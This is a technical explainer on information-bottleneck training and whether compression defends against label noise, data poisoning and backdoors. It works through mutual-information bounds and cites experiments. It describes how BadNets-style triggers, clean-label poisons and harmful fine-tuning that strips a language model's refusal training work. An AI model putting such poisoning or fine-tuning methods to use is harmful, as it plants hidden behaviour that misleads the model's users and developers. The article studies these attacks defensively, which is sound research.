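# Information-bottleneck training and poisoned, mislabelled or harmful training examples

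## The information bottleneck and the kinds of bad training data

The information bottleneck is a way of training a model to keep whatever in its input predicts the label and discard the rest. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) proposed it in *The information bottleneck method* to solve an old problem in data compression, which is deciding which details matter before discarding any. In their example, a transcript of speech takes up far fewer bits than the sound wave and keeps all the words, but it is a poor summary for anyone who wants to know who was speaking. They therefore defined relevant details as those that help predict a second variable, the one of interest.

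Researchers later used the method to train neural networks, and it gained a reputation for robustness, mostly to inputs that someone tampers with after training. Whether that robustness extends to wrong or planted training data depends on what the training compresses and on the kind of bad data.

### Mutual information and the objective

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. A label that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy H(Y) of one bit, like a fair coin. Mutual information, I(X;Y), measures how much of that uncertainty disappears, on average, for someone who learns X:

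$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

If a set of legible images is half handwritten zeros and half ones, and every label is correct, the image determines the label and I(X;Y) is one bit. If a random fifth of the labels are wrong, the four combinations of digit and label have probabilities 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1. Each would have probability 0.25 if image and label were independent, so I(X;Y) is 0.8 × log₂(0.4/0.25) + 0.2 × log₂(0.1/0.25), or about 0.28 bits. Mislabelling one image in five therefore removes almost three quarters of the information.

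Now let Z stand for the model's internal representation of an input, in a neural network the activations of some layer. Information bottleneck (IB) training looks for the Z that minimises

$$-I(Y;Z) + \beta\, I(X;Z)$$

The first term falls as Z becomes more informative about the label. The second adds a penalty of β for every bit that Z retains about the input, whether or not the bit helps predict the label. With β at zero, the model can keep the whole image without penalty. As β rises, the model drops details that lower the first term by less than they raise the second, such as the slant of a stroke or the grey of the background. Z depends on the label only through the input, so it can never hold more information about Y than about X. As Wu, Fischer and colleagues showed in *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck* (2019), this means that once β reaches 1, no representation does better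 than one that ignores the image altogether.

In the formula, Y is the label in the training set, whether or not it matches what the image shows. Anyone who controls some of the labels therefore controls part of what counts as relevant.

### The variational version

Mutual information is hard to compute, and the exact method works only for discrete data or for variables that are jointly Gaussian, which rules out photographs. Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, got round this by replacing each term with a bound that a network can optimise by ordinary gradient descent. Their variational information bottleneck (VIB) minimises an average over the N training examples:

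$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p(z|x_n)}\big[-\log q(y_n|z)\big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[p(z|x_n)\,\|\,r(z)\big]\Big)$$

The first part is the cross-entropy loss used in ordinary classifiers. It is small when the decoder q, the part of the network that reads Z, gives the training label a high probability. The second part is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical.

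For each input x, the encoder p(z|x) outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each coordinate of Z (256 coordinates in the main experiments), and training samples z from the resulting Gaussian. The prior r(z) is a fixed Gaussian with mean zero and variance one in every coordinate, the same for all inputs. If the encoder's output matches the prior for every input, the KL penalty is zero, but z carries no information about the input. To make two images distinguishable, the encoder has to move their means away from zero or shrink their standard deviations until the two Gaussians stop overlapping, and either change increases the KL penalty. For a coordinate with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the penalty is ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

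The noise is essential because a noiseless real number can hold unlimited detail in its decimals. Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues (2024), in *Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning*, cite earlier work by Amjad and Geiger for the result that I(X;Z) is infinite for a deterministic network with continuous inputs. Kirsch, Lyle and Gal (2020) show in *Unpacking Information Bottlenecks* that without noise, a network can keep lowering the entropy of Z by scaling its activations towards zero, with no effect on training error until it reaches the limits of the computer's numerical precision.

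Alemi and colleagues trained a VIB classifier on ImageNet, about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, using features from an existing network that scored 80.4% unmodified. At β = 0.01, the representation kept roughly 45 bits per image and the classifier was right 80.12% of the time. At β = 0, the representation kept over 10,000 bits and the classifier was right 78.87% of the time. So nearly all of those bits were unnecessary, at least for classifying ordinary photographs.

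It is less clear that the IB principle causes such gains. Kirsch and colleagues make the same point about the literature up to 2020, and their own simplified objective combines three ordinary regularisers: dropout (switching off random units during training), Gaussian noise on the features and a penalty on the features' squared size. When a VIB model beats a plain network, noise and a penalty alone might also have beaten the plain network.

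### Which way β points

Here β multiplies the compression term, as in Alemi and colleagues' paper, so a larger β means a tighter bottleneck. Much of the literature does the opposite. Tishby and colleagues minimised I(X;Z) − βI(Y;Z), where a larger β means a looser bottleneck, and both Wu and colleagues and *Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (2023) follow them. Weingarten and colleagues use both forms in one paper. The two forms have the same solutions when β in one is replaced by 1/β in the other. Kirsch and colleagues also discuss a third form, which penalises only information about the input that the label does not account for. Its weight corresponds to β/(1 − β), which is close to β when β is small.

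Wu and colleagues trained VIB models on handwritten zeros and ones and flipped each label with probability 0.2, the case worked out above. Their β is the reciprocal of the one used here. Accuracy on the true labels stayed at chance until their β reached 3.25, then rose sharply, so in the convention used here the model learns nothing while β exceeds about 0.31. With heavy noise, their threshold could rise to around 500, which is a β of 0.002 here. Bad labels thus narrow the range of compression at which a model can learn at all, whether or not compression helps it.

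### Compressing the representation, compressing the weights

"Compression" can mean two things in this literature. IB and VIB compress the representation by limiting I(X;Z), the information that the activations Z keep about each input X. Compression can also mean limiting I(W;S), the information that the trained weights W contain about the training set S. Achille and Soatto, whose work Wu and colleagues discuss, applied the IB objective to the weights.

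A limit on I(X;Z) does not necessarily limit I(W;S). Suppose again that a fifth of the zeros and ones are mislabelled, and that a large network memorises the whole training set. Its representation can be a single bit that matches the training label of every image, including the wrong ones. One bit per image is the least that can still identify the class, and the prediction term is at its best possible value on the training set. The damage is in the weights, which have to store which images the annotators got wrong. A limit on I(W;S) directly restricts this stored information, which a limit on I(X;Z) can leave untouched.

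### Kinds of bad data

Bad training examples differ in who chose them and in what that person wanted. The main kinds, with adversarial examples added for contrast, are these:

| Kind | Who chose it | Aim | Does anyone alter inputs at test time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label noise | Nobody, with intent to harm | None | No |
| Availability poison | An attacker | Lower accuracy on all inputs | No |
| Targeted poison | An attacker | Change the output on one chosen input | No |
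| Backdoor | An attacker | Get a chosen output whenever a trigger appears | Yes, by adding the trigger |
| Harmful fine-tuning examples | Whoever supplies the fine-tuning data | Bring back behaviour that safety training removed | No |
| Adversarial example (training data untouched) | An attacker | Change the output on an altered input | Yes |

Label noise comes from tired annotators, ambiguous pictures and careless web scraping. Researchers simulate it as symmetric noise, which spreads errors evenly over the classes, or as asymmetric noise, which swaps similar classes. For example, asymmetric noise might swap the labels of two speed-limit signs but never label either as a stop sign. Asymmetric noise looks more like a pattern, so it may be harder to ignore.

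The survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) and the taxonomy from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classify attacks in nearly the same way, though Cinà and colleagues say "indiscriminate" where NIST says "availability". The crudest availability poison is label flipping, in which the attacker mislabels some examples without changing the inputs. NIST notes that this may require a large share of the data. According to Cinà and colleagues, random flips are also a weak choice for the attacker, but finding the best ones is computationally intractable. NIST also describes a subtler attack on spam filters, in which attackers planted "spam" full of words from legitimate mail until the filter began to block real messages. Victims can usually notice an availability poison because accuracy falls.

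A targeted poison is much harder to notice. An attacker who controls the labels can easily make one by inserting a few examples that resemble the target, with the wrong label. Researchers have therefore concentrated on the clean-label case, where every poisoned example is correctly labelled. One method, feature collision, imperceptibly alters a training image until the model's internal representation of it closely matches that of the target. The model then tends to assign the target to the poisoned image's class.

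Backdoors date back to BadNets, which Gu and colleagues published in 2017. They put a small patch, the trigger, on some training images and changed those images' labels to a class of their choice. The classifier learned to associate the patch with that class and then assigned the class to any image with the patch. A trigger can also be a faint pattern blended over the whole image, or something natural such as sunglasses on a face. Clean-label backdoors usually need more poisoned examples, but the attacker does not need access to the labels.

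Harmful fine-tuning trains a language model on examples of compliance with dangerous requests, which undoes the developer's earlier training to refuse them. The answers in these examples may be accurate and well written, but the model should not have given them, so "mislabelled" describes them poorly.

### Adversarial examples are a different problem

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly, after training, so that the model gets it wrong. Most claims that IB makes models robust are about adversarial examples. Alemi and colleagues slightly altered 30 ImageNet photographs to try to make models label them "soccer ball". This worked on all 30 with an ordinary network and on 17 with the VIB model, which misclassified the other 13 as something else. Weingarten and colleagues also test against altered images and text.

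Not all of these results have held up. Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021), in *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, attacked VIB models trained on handwritten digits. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to half its range can turn every picture the same flat grey, so no classifier should beat the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits. The VIB models beat it because the gradients that the attack followed were misleading, which made the models look more robust than they were. A multi-step attack with enough random restarts reduced their accuracy to zero. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, some models trained with a close relative of VIB outperformed an undefended network under the strongest attacks, but the results varied widely between random seeds.

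Even if the original claims had held up in full, they would be weak evidence about poisoning. An adversarial example is given to a model that has already learned from sound data. Poisoning changes what the model learns, and fitting the poisoned data lowers the training loss. A backdoor attack combines the two by altering both training data and test inputs, and NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks that need control over both. But the trigger works because the model learned to respond to it in training, and the attacker can make it as large and visible as they like.

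### Two measures

Clean accuracy is the share of correct answers on untouched, correctly labelled test inputs. It is enough to measure the effect of label noise and availability poisons. Targeted poisons and backdoors also require the attack success rate, which is the share of targeted or triggered inputs on which the attacker gets the intended output.

Clean accuracy and attack success rate mean little without each other. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) reports both for a BadNets attack on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. With no defence, the model has a clean accuracy of 73.14% and an attack success rate of 100%, so checking accuracy alone would not reveal the attack. NAD, an established defence, cuts the success rate to 0.03% but lowers accuracy to 61.56%. The paper's own method reaches a success rate of 0.00% and an accuracy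 of 75.53%. Reporting both matters especially for IB, because too large a β makes the model give every input the same answer. Unless that answer is the attacker's, the attack success rate is then zero even though the model is useless.

### Why compression looked like a defence

A model that can store only a little information about its training set should keep the patterns that many examples share and drop the unusual ones, and bad examples are presumably unusual. Alemi and colleagues made a similar argument about inputs, that because the model encodes each image as a probability distribution, small idiosyncratic changes have trouble getting through the bottleneck. Wu and colleagues give a more exact analysis, in which the point at which an IB model starts to learn depends on a "conspicuous subset" of the data, the largest group of examples that are typical, confidently labelled and labelled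 differently from the rest. Scattered wrong labels are unlikely to form such a group. Kirsch and colleagues cite earlier work in which IB training reduced overfitting to random labels.

Early results suggest that this is too simple. *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough* (2025) finds that VIB loses accuracy as label noise grows on CIFAR-10N, a version of CIFAR-10 with real annotators' mistakes, and that training can collapse when the noise is extreme; a version of IB for graphs gradually fits the wrong labels. The falling accuracy shows that the bottleneck fails to filter out the errors, but not that VIB is worse than ordinary training, which noise also hurts.

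Backdoor attacks undermine the assumption that bad examples are odd. Poisoned examples often reach a low loss early in training, according to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025). This makes sense because hundreds of images with the same patch and the same label form a regular pattern, one far simpler than the features that identify a dog. The poisoned examples meet Wu and colleagues' criteria fairly well, except perhaps for size. A trigger takes very few bits to represent and predicts its label almost perfectly, so a tight bottleneck may well keep it.

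## Theory: what compressing the representation does to bad labels

Two theoretical results lead to different predictions about bad labels. One suggests that IB training learns large, consistently labelled groups first and small groups late, which might leave out many bad examples. The other shows that the best representation copies every training label, including the bad ones, unless compression is so strong that it learns nothing. Which result applies depends on whether the input fully determines the training label or the label is partly random.

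### The threshold for learning from noisy labels

A representation Z that ignores the input scores zero on the IB objective, because it holds no information about X or Y. Another representation does better only if −I(Y;Z) + βI(X;Z) is below zero, which requires β to be smaller than I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z), the number of bits about the label per bit about the input. Wu and colleagues show that the threshold for learning is the largest value of this ratio that any representation can reach. When β is above that threshold, ignoring the input minimizes the objective.

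For two equally common classes whose labels flip with probability p, the ratio takes only a few lines. Let Z be a faint hint, a single bit that agrees with the true class with probability ½ + ε for some small ε. Such a hint holds about (2/ln 2)ε² bits about the input. The flips reduce its agreement with the training label to ½ + ε(1 − 2p), so it holds about (2/ln 2)ε²(1 − 2p)² bits about the label. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the condition for learning:

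$$\beta < (1-2p)^2$$

Stronger hints about the true class give less information about the noisy label per bit stored. At 20% noise, storing the true class outright takes one bit and gives the 0.28 bits worked out earlier, whereas the faint hint gives 0.36 bits per bit stored.

On the handwritten zeros and ones with 20% of labels flipped, the formula therefore gives 0.36, and learning began near 0.31. The size of the network may explain part of the gap. When Wu and colleagues compared encoders with 512 and 128 units per hidden layer, the smaller ones started to learn only under weaker compression, as if their labels were noisier than they really were. On artificial data, two well-separated clouds of points in a plane, the formula and the observed onset agree closely:

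| Share of labels flipped | Threshold from the formula | β at which VIB began to learn |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 40% | 0.040 | 0.041 |
| 48% | 0.0016 | 0.0017 |

This is good evidence for the formula, but not for the idea that compression filters out noise. The flips in this analysis are independent of the image, and Z depends only on the image, so Z cannot encode the flips at any β. β only determines whether the model learns the true class, which is all there is to learn.

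### The group that the model learns first

For data with any number of classes and any pattern of errors, Wu and colleagues prove a more general condition. In the convention used here, the model can learn whenever

$$\beta < \max_{\Omega}\ \frac{\sum_y \frac{p(y|\Omega)^2}{p(y)} - 1}{\frac{1}{p(\Omega)} - 1}$$

Here Ω is any group of inputs, p(Ω) is its share of the data, and p(y|Ω) is the distribution of training labels within it. The numerator is large when the group's labels are mostly the same and rare in the rest of the data. The denominator is small when the group is large. The group that maximises the fraction is the conspicuous subset, and learning starts there. With two balanced classes, p(Ω) is ½, so the denominator is 1 and the numerator is (1 − 2p)², as before.

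To see which group comes first among all ten handwritten digits, they trained a network to find the function of the image with the best ratio. It separated most of the ones from the other digits. For CIFAR-10 they imitated realistic labelling mistakes with an average error rate of 20%. Cats were labelled as dogs 28% of the time and almost never as trucks. The estimated and observed thresholds were both 0.954, far above the 0.36 for random flips between two classes at the same rate. Errors between similar classes leave broad groups intact, so the labels still separate animals from vehicles, which is probably enough for learning to start.

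To reach this threshold, Wu and colleagues started every model at β = 0.01 and raised β to its target over the first 10,000 training steps, because the same network trained from scratch began to learn only when β was below 0.4.

The formula is the best theoretical argument that IB training learns small poisons last. Suppose a dataset has ten equally common classes, and an attacker stamps a trigger on a random 1% of the images and relabels them as cats. Cats now make up 10.9% of the labels and every other class 9.9%. For an ordinary class such as dogs, including the few dogs that carry the trigger, the fraction is about 0.99. For the triggered group it is (1/0.109 − 1)/(1/0.01 − 1), or about 0.083. Neither figure appears in the paper, but both follow from its formula. A β of 0.5 would then seem to let the model learn the classes but not the trigger.

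That reading goes beyond the formula, which gives only the β below which a model stops ignoring its input. It doesn't determine what the model represents after that. Wu and colleagues suggest that once the model has learned the first group, the remaining examples behave like a new dataset with its own threshold. Wu's doctoral thesis, *Intelligence, physics and information* (2020), extends this work and finds that in classification each later transition corresponds to learning new classes. But by those later transitions Z already holds information about the input, so the condition above no longer determines when the model learns a new group.

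The formula is also loose for rare groups. It is a sufficient condition, which guarantees learning below a certain β without ruling it out above, and its proof considers only slight departures from a representation that ignores the input. A strong signal that is rarely sent works better for a rare group. Suppose Z flags a few of the triggered images and takes the same value for all other inputs. Each flag narrows the input down to 1% of the data, which gives log₂(1/0.01) = 6.64 bits about the input, and narrows the label down to one with a frequency of 10.9%, which gives log₂(1/0.109) = 3.20 bits about the label. The ratio of label bits to input bits is 0.48, almost six times the figure from the formula. By the exact criterion, representing the trigger alone therefore improves the objective at any β below 0.48.

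Ordinary label noise can even make the trigger more informative per bit than an ordinary class. If 40% of the untouched labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over the other classes, a flag for an ordinary class gives only about 0.33 bits of information about the label for each bit the representation keeps about the input. The triggered images are all labelled as cats, so their flag still gives 0.48. The attacker fully controls confidence, which is one of the three things that make a group conspicuous.

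### When the input settles the label

If the backdoored dataset has no other errors, an image and the attacker's rule together determine the training label, so Y is a deterministic function of X. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) proves that in this case copying the label, Z = Y, minimises the IB objective for every β from 0 to 1.

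The proof rests on two limits. One is the inequality I(Y;Z) ≤ I(X;Z) from the previous section. The other is that Z cannot hold more information about the label than the label contains, so I(Y;Z) ≤ H(Y). For any β between 0 and 1,

$$
\begin{aligned}
-I(Y;Z) + \beta I(X;Z) &\ \ge\ -(1-\beta)\,I(Y;Z) && \text{because } I(X;Z) \ge I(Y;Z)\\
&\ \ge\ -(1-\beta)\,H(Y) && \text{because } I(Y;Z) \le H(Y)\\
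&\ =\ -I(Y;Y) + \beta I(X;Y) && \text{because } I(X;Y) = H(Y)
\end{aligned}
$$

The last line is the value of the objective at Z = Y, which is a valid representation because the input determines the label. So no representation can score lower than a copy of the label. The argument holds for any rule in which the input determines the label, however arbitrary, including one that labels dogs as cats whenever there is a yellow square in the corner of the image.

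It also follows from the same lines that, if β is strictly between 0 and 1, a representation reaches the minimum only when both inequalities are equalities. The first equality means that Z holds nothing about the image beyond its training label, and the second means that Z determines the training label exactly. Every optimal representation therefore reproduces the bad labels and erases whatever distinguished the badly labelled images from others with the same label. A dog with a yellow square and a genuine cat get the same representation. Perfect compression would merge the poisoned images with the cats, so a defender could not find them by looking for a separate cluster inside the network.

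Raising β therefore does not gradually remove more detail. Kolchinsky and colleagues confirmed this on images of the ten handwritten digits with correct labels. Their network passed each image through a layer of just two noisy units, and they ran it 20 times at each value of β and kept the best run. With β at zero, the layer kept about 11.5 bits (8 nats) per image. As soon as β rose above zero, this dropped to the 3.32 bits needed to name one of ten digits, and each digit formed its own compact cluster. At a β of about 0.45, all the digits collapsed into a single cluster. In theory this should happen at a β of 1, and they attribute the difference to practical details of training. In these runs, no value of β gave a stable compromise between keeping the whole label and keeping nothing.

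Replacing the penalty βI(X;Z) with βI(X;Z)² can produce such compromises, because each β then gives its own level of compression. With this penalty, the digits in the same experiment merged into six clusters at β = 0.2 and three at β = 0.5. In one run the three clusters were the ones, the sevens and everything else, and other runs grouped the digits differently.

Stronger compression does not help against poisons either. At every level of compression below H(Y), the best representations still satisfy I(X;Z) = I(Y;Z), so they depend on the image only through its training label. Compression may merge the "cat" and "truck" labels or discard the labels of a random half of the images, but it affects triggered dogs labelled "cat" in the same way as the other images with that label.

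Another variant, the deterministic information bottleneck, penalises the entropy H(Z) instead of I(X;Z). Kolchinsky and colleagues show that it has the same problem, because copying the label is again optimal for every β from 0 to 1.

### A backdoor measured in bits

The ten-class example above makes the general proof more concrete. The figures below compare three representations that a network might learn. They are calculated directly from the definitions and are not a published result.

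| What Z contains | Information about the image, I(X;Z) | Information about the training label, I(Y;Z) |
|---|---|---|
| The training label (follows the trigger) | 3.3213 bits | 3.3213 bits |
| The true class (ignores the trigger) | 3.3219 bits | 3.2486 bits |
| The true class and whether there is a trigger | 3.4027 bits | 3.3213 bits |

The first row is the entropy of the labels. One class has a share of 0.109 and the other nine have 0.099 each, so the entropy is slightly below the log₂ 10 = 3.3219 bits of ten equal classes. The second row uses the full log₂ 10 bits but predicts the label less well. Of the images that really show dogs, 1% are labelled "cat", and a Z that contains only "dog" doesn't show which ones. The remaining uncertainty about the label is 0.0808 bits for each of the nine classes that the attacker relabels and zero for genuine cats, or 0.0727 bits on average.

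Following the trigger thus keeps less information about the input and predicts the labels more accurately. It scores better on the objective by 0.0727 + 0.0006β, an advantage that grows very slightly as compression gets stronger. As long as the labels follow a fixed rule, compression never favours dropping the trigger, in this example or at any other poisoning rate.

The third row shows what compression removes. A network with no compression penalty might represent a triggered dog as both a dog and an image with a yellow square. This representation predicts the training label perfectly but uses 0.0814 bits more than the label alone. For any β above zero, the objective therefore favours discarding the fact that the image shows a dog, which is ideal for the attacker.

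The calculation uses exact mutual information, while VIB uses its KL penalty as a stand-in, but this probably changes little here. The KL penalty for an image depends only on where the encoder places it and how widely it spreads the noise. If the ten classes occupy ten equally distant clusters, a dog image with the trigger incurs the same penalty in the cat cluster as in the dog cluster, and the prediction term still favours the cat cluster.

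A more serious limit is that the calculation allows the encoder to be any function. A real encoder has a limited number of units and must learn to detect the trigger by gradient descent, and the reward for detecting it is only 0.0727 bits per image on average. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the reward falls to about 0.01 bits. With so small a reward, a network might fail to learn the trigger, particularly if the trigger is faint or varies from image to image. But that failure would come from the difficulty of learning the trigger, not from the penalty on I(X;Z), and the same network without a bottleneck might fail too.

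Real labels also contain ordinary errors, so the input rarely determines them completely. Kolchinsky and colleagues show that their result still holds approximately when labels depart slightly from a fixed rule. If the joint distribution of inputs and labels is within a distance ε of a deterministic one, the best Z's information about the label is at most γ/(1 − β) below H(Y), where γ = −3ε log ε + 5ε log K and K is the number of classes.

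With ten classes and random errors in one label out of 200, ε is 0.01 and γ is about 0.37 bits. At β = 0.5 the shortfall could be as much as 0.73 bits, ten times what the trigger is worth in the example. So the theorem guarantees that the best representation stays close to the training labels overall, but not that a 1% trigger survives. The flag calculation partly settles whether it does. Ordinary errors do not change the value of a flag on the triggered images, so a representation with no other information about the input would still gain from adding the flag at any β below 0.48.

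### Memorised errors

If no two images in a finite training set are identical, each image has exactly one label, so the labels are a deterministic function of the images. Kolchinsky and colleagues point out that this is usually the case in classification. It holds for mislabelled images too, even though nobody can predict from an image whether its annotator made a mistake. The proof therefore applies unchanged, with the table of images and labels as the labelling rule. At every β up to 1, the best representation of the training set is a copy of its labels, even if all the labels are random.

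This is why a single bit per image was enough to memorise the mislabelled zeros and ones in the previous section. A bit that states the true digit takes up the same space but predicts only 0.28 bits of the label, so the objective favours memorising the wrong labels by 0.72 bits per image. This is ten times the advantage of following the trigger in the backdoor example, although scattered errors are surely much harder to learn than a rare trigger.

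This is consistent with the noise threshold of 0.36 because the two results concern different distributions. The threshold applies to an unlimited supply of images whose labels are drawn with a chance of error each time, so the same image can get different labels on different draws. Even given the image, 0.72 bits of uncertainty about the label remain, so no representation can carry more than 0.28 bits of information about it. In a finite set of distinct images with fixed labels, that uncertainty is zero. The condition for a conspicuous subset gives the same answer when applied to such a set. Wu and colleagues prove that when the labels are a deterministic function of the input, the threshold is exactly 1, whatever noise rate produced them.

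This difference affects how to interpret their CIFAR-10 result. They drew the label errors afresh during training, so the network had no fixed errors to memorise and should have followed the theory for unlimited training data, as it did. Real mislabelled datasets have fixed errors, which a network can learn over hundreds of passes. The close match between prediction and experiment therefore supports the formula only when the network cannot memorise the errors.

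*Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough* bases its case against IB on a similar point, arguing that when Y mixes clean and noisy labels, maximising I(Y;Z) pushes Z to capture the noise along with the signal. The paper presents this as a general weakness of IB, but the argument works only when the input, or the memorised table, determines which labels are wrong. Z could not capture errors that were fresh and independent of the image.

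The noise threshold also doesn't explain why VIB collapsed at 50% symmetric noise in that paper. The paper used a β of 0.01, but under the formula, VIB can learn at any β below about 0.2 with ten classes and that much noise.

A real network falls somewhere between the two theories. Early in training, it has not had time to memorise individual images and its labels behave like noisy draws, so it learns the classes. Later, if it has enough capacity, it can memorise the label of each training image. The penalty on I(X;Z) does not prevent this, because the network stores the exceptions in its weights.

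## Theory: limiting what the weights store about the training set

Limiting I(W;S), the information the weights store about the training set, should restrict memorisation more directly than limiting I(X;Z), the information the representation keeps about the input. The theory supports this for random label noise but mostly not for a trigger, which takes so few bits to store that any limit loose enough to let a network learn the classes probably lets it learn the trigger too.

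### Why ordinary training rewards memorising

Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, split the usual training loss into several parts, one of which measures memorisation. Harutyunyan, Reing and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights*, give a simpler version for a fixed source of data. Let X now stand for all the inputs in the training set and Y for all their labels, so that S consists of X and Y. The weights W count as random, because they depend on which examples ended up in the training set and on the random numbers that training uses. If f is the probability that the network gives to the labels, its expected cross-entropy on the training set is

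$$H_{p,f}(Y|X,W) = H(Y|X) - I(W;Y|X) + \mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{KL}\big[p(Y|X,W)\,\|\,f(Y|X,W)\big]$$

H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains about the labels given the inputs, and training cannot change it. The KL divergence compares the network's probabilities with the best possible predictions from the weights and the inputs, and it is never negative. The middle term is subtracted, so every bit that the weights hold about the labels, beyond what the inputs reveal, lowers the loss by one bit.

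The proof has two steps. A cross-entropy always equals an entropy plus a KL divergence, and the entropy here is H(Y|X,W). By the definition of mutual information, this equals H(Y|X) − I(W;Y|X). (Harutyunyan and colleagues print p(Y|X) inside the last term, which looks like a slip. A network that has memorised noisy labels has a loss of zero, but the divergence they print would then be infinite.)

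With 20% symmetric noise in ten classes, H(Y|X) is 1.36 bits per example: 0.72 bits for whether the label is wrong and, on average, 0.63 bits for which wrong label it is. A network that recognises every image, gives the true class a probability of 80% and splits the rest evenly among the other classes has an average loss of 1.36 bits. It can only reduce this loss further by memorising labels. Over 50,000 examples, memorisation can reduce the total loss by about 67,800 bits, and gradient descent on the training loss pushes the network towards that reduction.

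Achille and Soatto's fuller version describes the source of the data by unknown parameters θ. One term measures what the weights have failed to learn about θ, and another measures label information that is unrelated to θ. Only the second counts as overfitting, and by that definition a backdoor is not overfitting. If an attacker gives the label "cat" to every image that contains a yellow square, this rule is part of the process that produced the dataset and therefore belongs to θ. Learning it lowers the loss, just as learning what dogs look like does.

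The attacker's rule fully determines the labels of triggered images, so these images add nothing to H(Y|X), which is an upper bound on I(W;Y|X). A network could keep I(W;Y|X) at zero and still give the attacker's label to every triggered image.

### A floor under the training errors

Harutyunyan and colleagues' Theorem 2.1 states that a model with little label information in its weights must get many training labels wrong. With k classes, and with eᵢ equal to 1 if the model gets the i-th training label wrong and 0 otherwise,

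$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i e_i\Big] \ \ge\ \frac{H(Y|X) - I(W;Y|X) - \sum_i H(e_i)}{\log_2(k-1)}$$

The proof uses Fano's inequality, which can be understood as a counting argument. Suppose someone has the weights and the images and wants to recover all the training labels. They can run the model on every image. Learning which predictions are wrong then takes at most the sum of the H(eᵢ) in bits. For each wrong prediction, they need at most log₂(k − 1) more bits to identify the training label among the other k − 1 labels. This extra information must cover the H(Y|X) − I(W;Y|X) bits of uncertainty about the labels that remain given the weights and images, so the less the weights contain about the labels, the more errors the model must make.

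If each label of the handwritten digits is changed, with probability 0.8, to a random wrong digit, a model whose weights hold no label information has an error rate of at least 80% on the training set. A model that read every digit correctly would also have an 80% error rate, because 80% of the labels are wrong. If the weights hold one bit per example, the minimum error falls to 40.5%. For 20% noise, the same formula gives a minimum of 20% at zero bits and about 3.8% at one bit per example.

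The theorem rules out memorisation but does not guarantee that the model learns anything. A model that guesses gets 90% of the noisy digits wrong and still satisfies the bound. The bound is tight only for evenly spread noise. If asymmetric noise gives a fifth of each class the label of one similar class, H(Y|X) is 0.72 bits and the formula gives a minimum error rate of about 9%, but any model without stored label information would have an error rate of at least 20%.

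Ordinary regularisers do not provide such a floor. On the digits with 80% noise, networks trained with dropout or weight decay (a penalty on large weights) soon passed 20% training accuracy, which, according to the theorem, requires storing noise. Penalising I(W;Y|X) directly is hard because nobody can compute it for a real network. Harutyunyan and colleagues bound it by the label information in the gradients, through which labels reach the weights. Their training method, LIMIT, replaces those gradients with predictions from an auxiliary network that does not see the labels.

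### Training on random labels

Achille and Soatto had already tested a cruder penalty, on all the information in the weights. They minimised

$$H_{p,f}(Y|X,W) + \beta\, I(W;S)$$

When the labels are completely random, memorising one more label lowers the first term by log₂ k bits and raises I(W;S) by the same amount, so it lowers the total loss only if β is below 1. This threshold should not depend on the size of the dataset or the design of the network.

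They trained a small version of AlexNet, an early image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10 images with random labels, for many values of β and many dataset sizes. The network fitted the labels almost perfectly at low β and stopped fitting them near β = 1, whatever the size of the dataset. Three different architectures, each trained on 10,000 random labels, all stopped fitting them at a β slightly below 1. With the real labels, the network could still fit the data without overfitting over a wide range of β above 1. This makes sense because the information needed to recognise dogs doesn't grow with the number of dog pictures, whereas the information needed to memorise random labels grows with the number of labels.

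In another run they held β at 0.1, trained on 30,000 images and varied the share of corrupted labels. Fitting entirely random labels took about 3 nats (4.3 bits) more per image than fitting the correct ones, while naming one of ten classes takes 2.30 nats (3.32 bits). The excess isn't surprising, because they could not compute I(W;S) and instead added random noise to the weights and used an upper bound that depends on how much noise each weight tolerates. That bound is defined only up to an arbitrary constant, so only differences between runs are informative. The experiments also contain no triggers.

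Achille and Soatto show that compressing the weights also limits the information in the representation, at least in their model. For a single linear layer whose weights carry multiplicative noise, they prove that I(X;Z), plus a term for the dependence between the coordinates of Z, increases with their measure of the information in the weights. For several layers, they have only an upper bound on I(X;Z). Compressing the representation does not, in general, limit the information in the weights, as shown by the network that memorised its labels with a one-bit representation.

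### Information and generalisation

Xu and Raginsky proved in 2017 that the information in the weights also limits the generalisation gap, the average difference between a model's loss on new examples and its loss on the training set. In the form that Harutyunyan and colleagues use, with n training examples,

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\text{test loss} - \text{training loss}]\,\big| \ \le\ \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\, I(W;S)}$$

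Here I(W;S) is in nats, and σ describes how widely the loss varies. For an error rate, which lies between 0 and 1, σ = ½ is enough. If the amount of information in the weights stays fixed, the bound shrinks as n grows.

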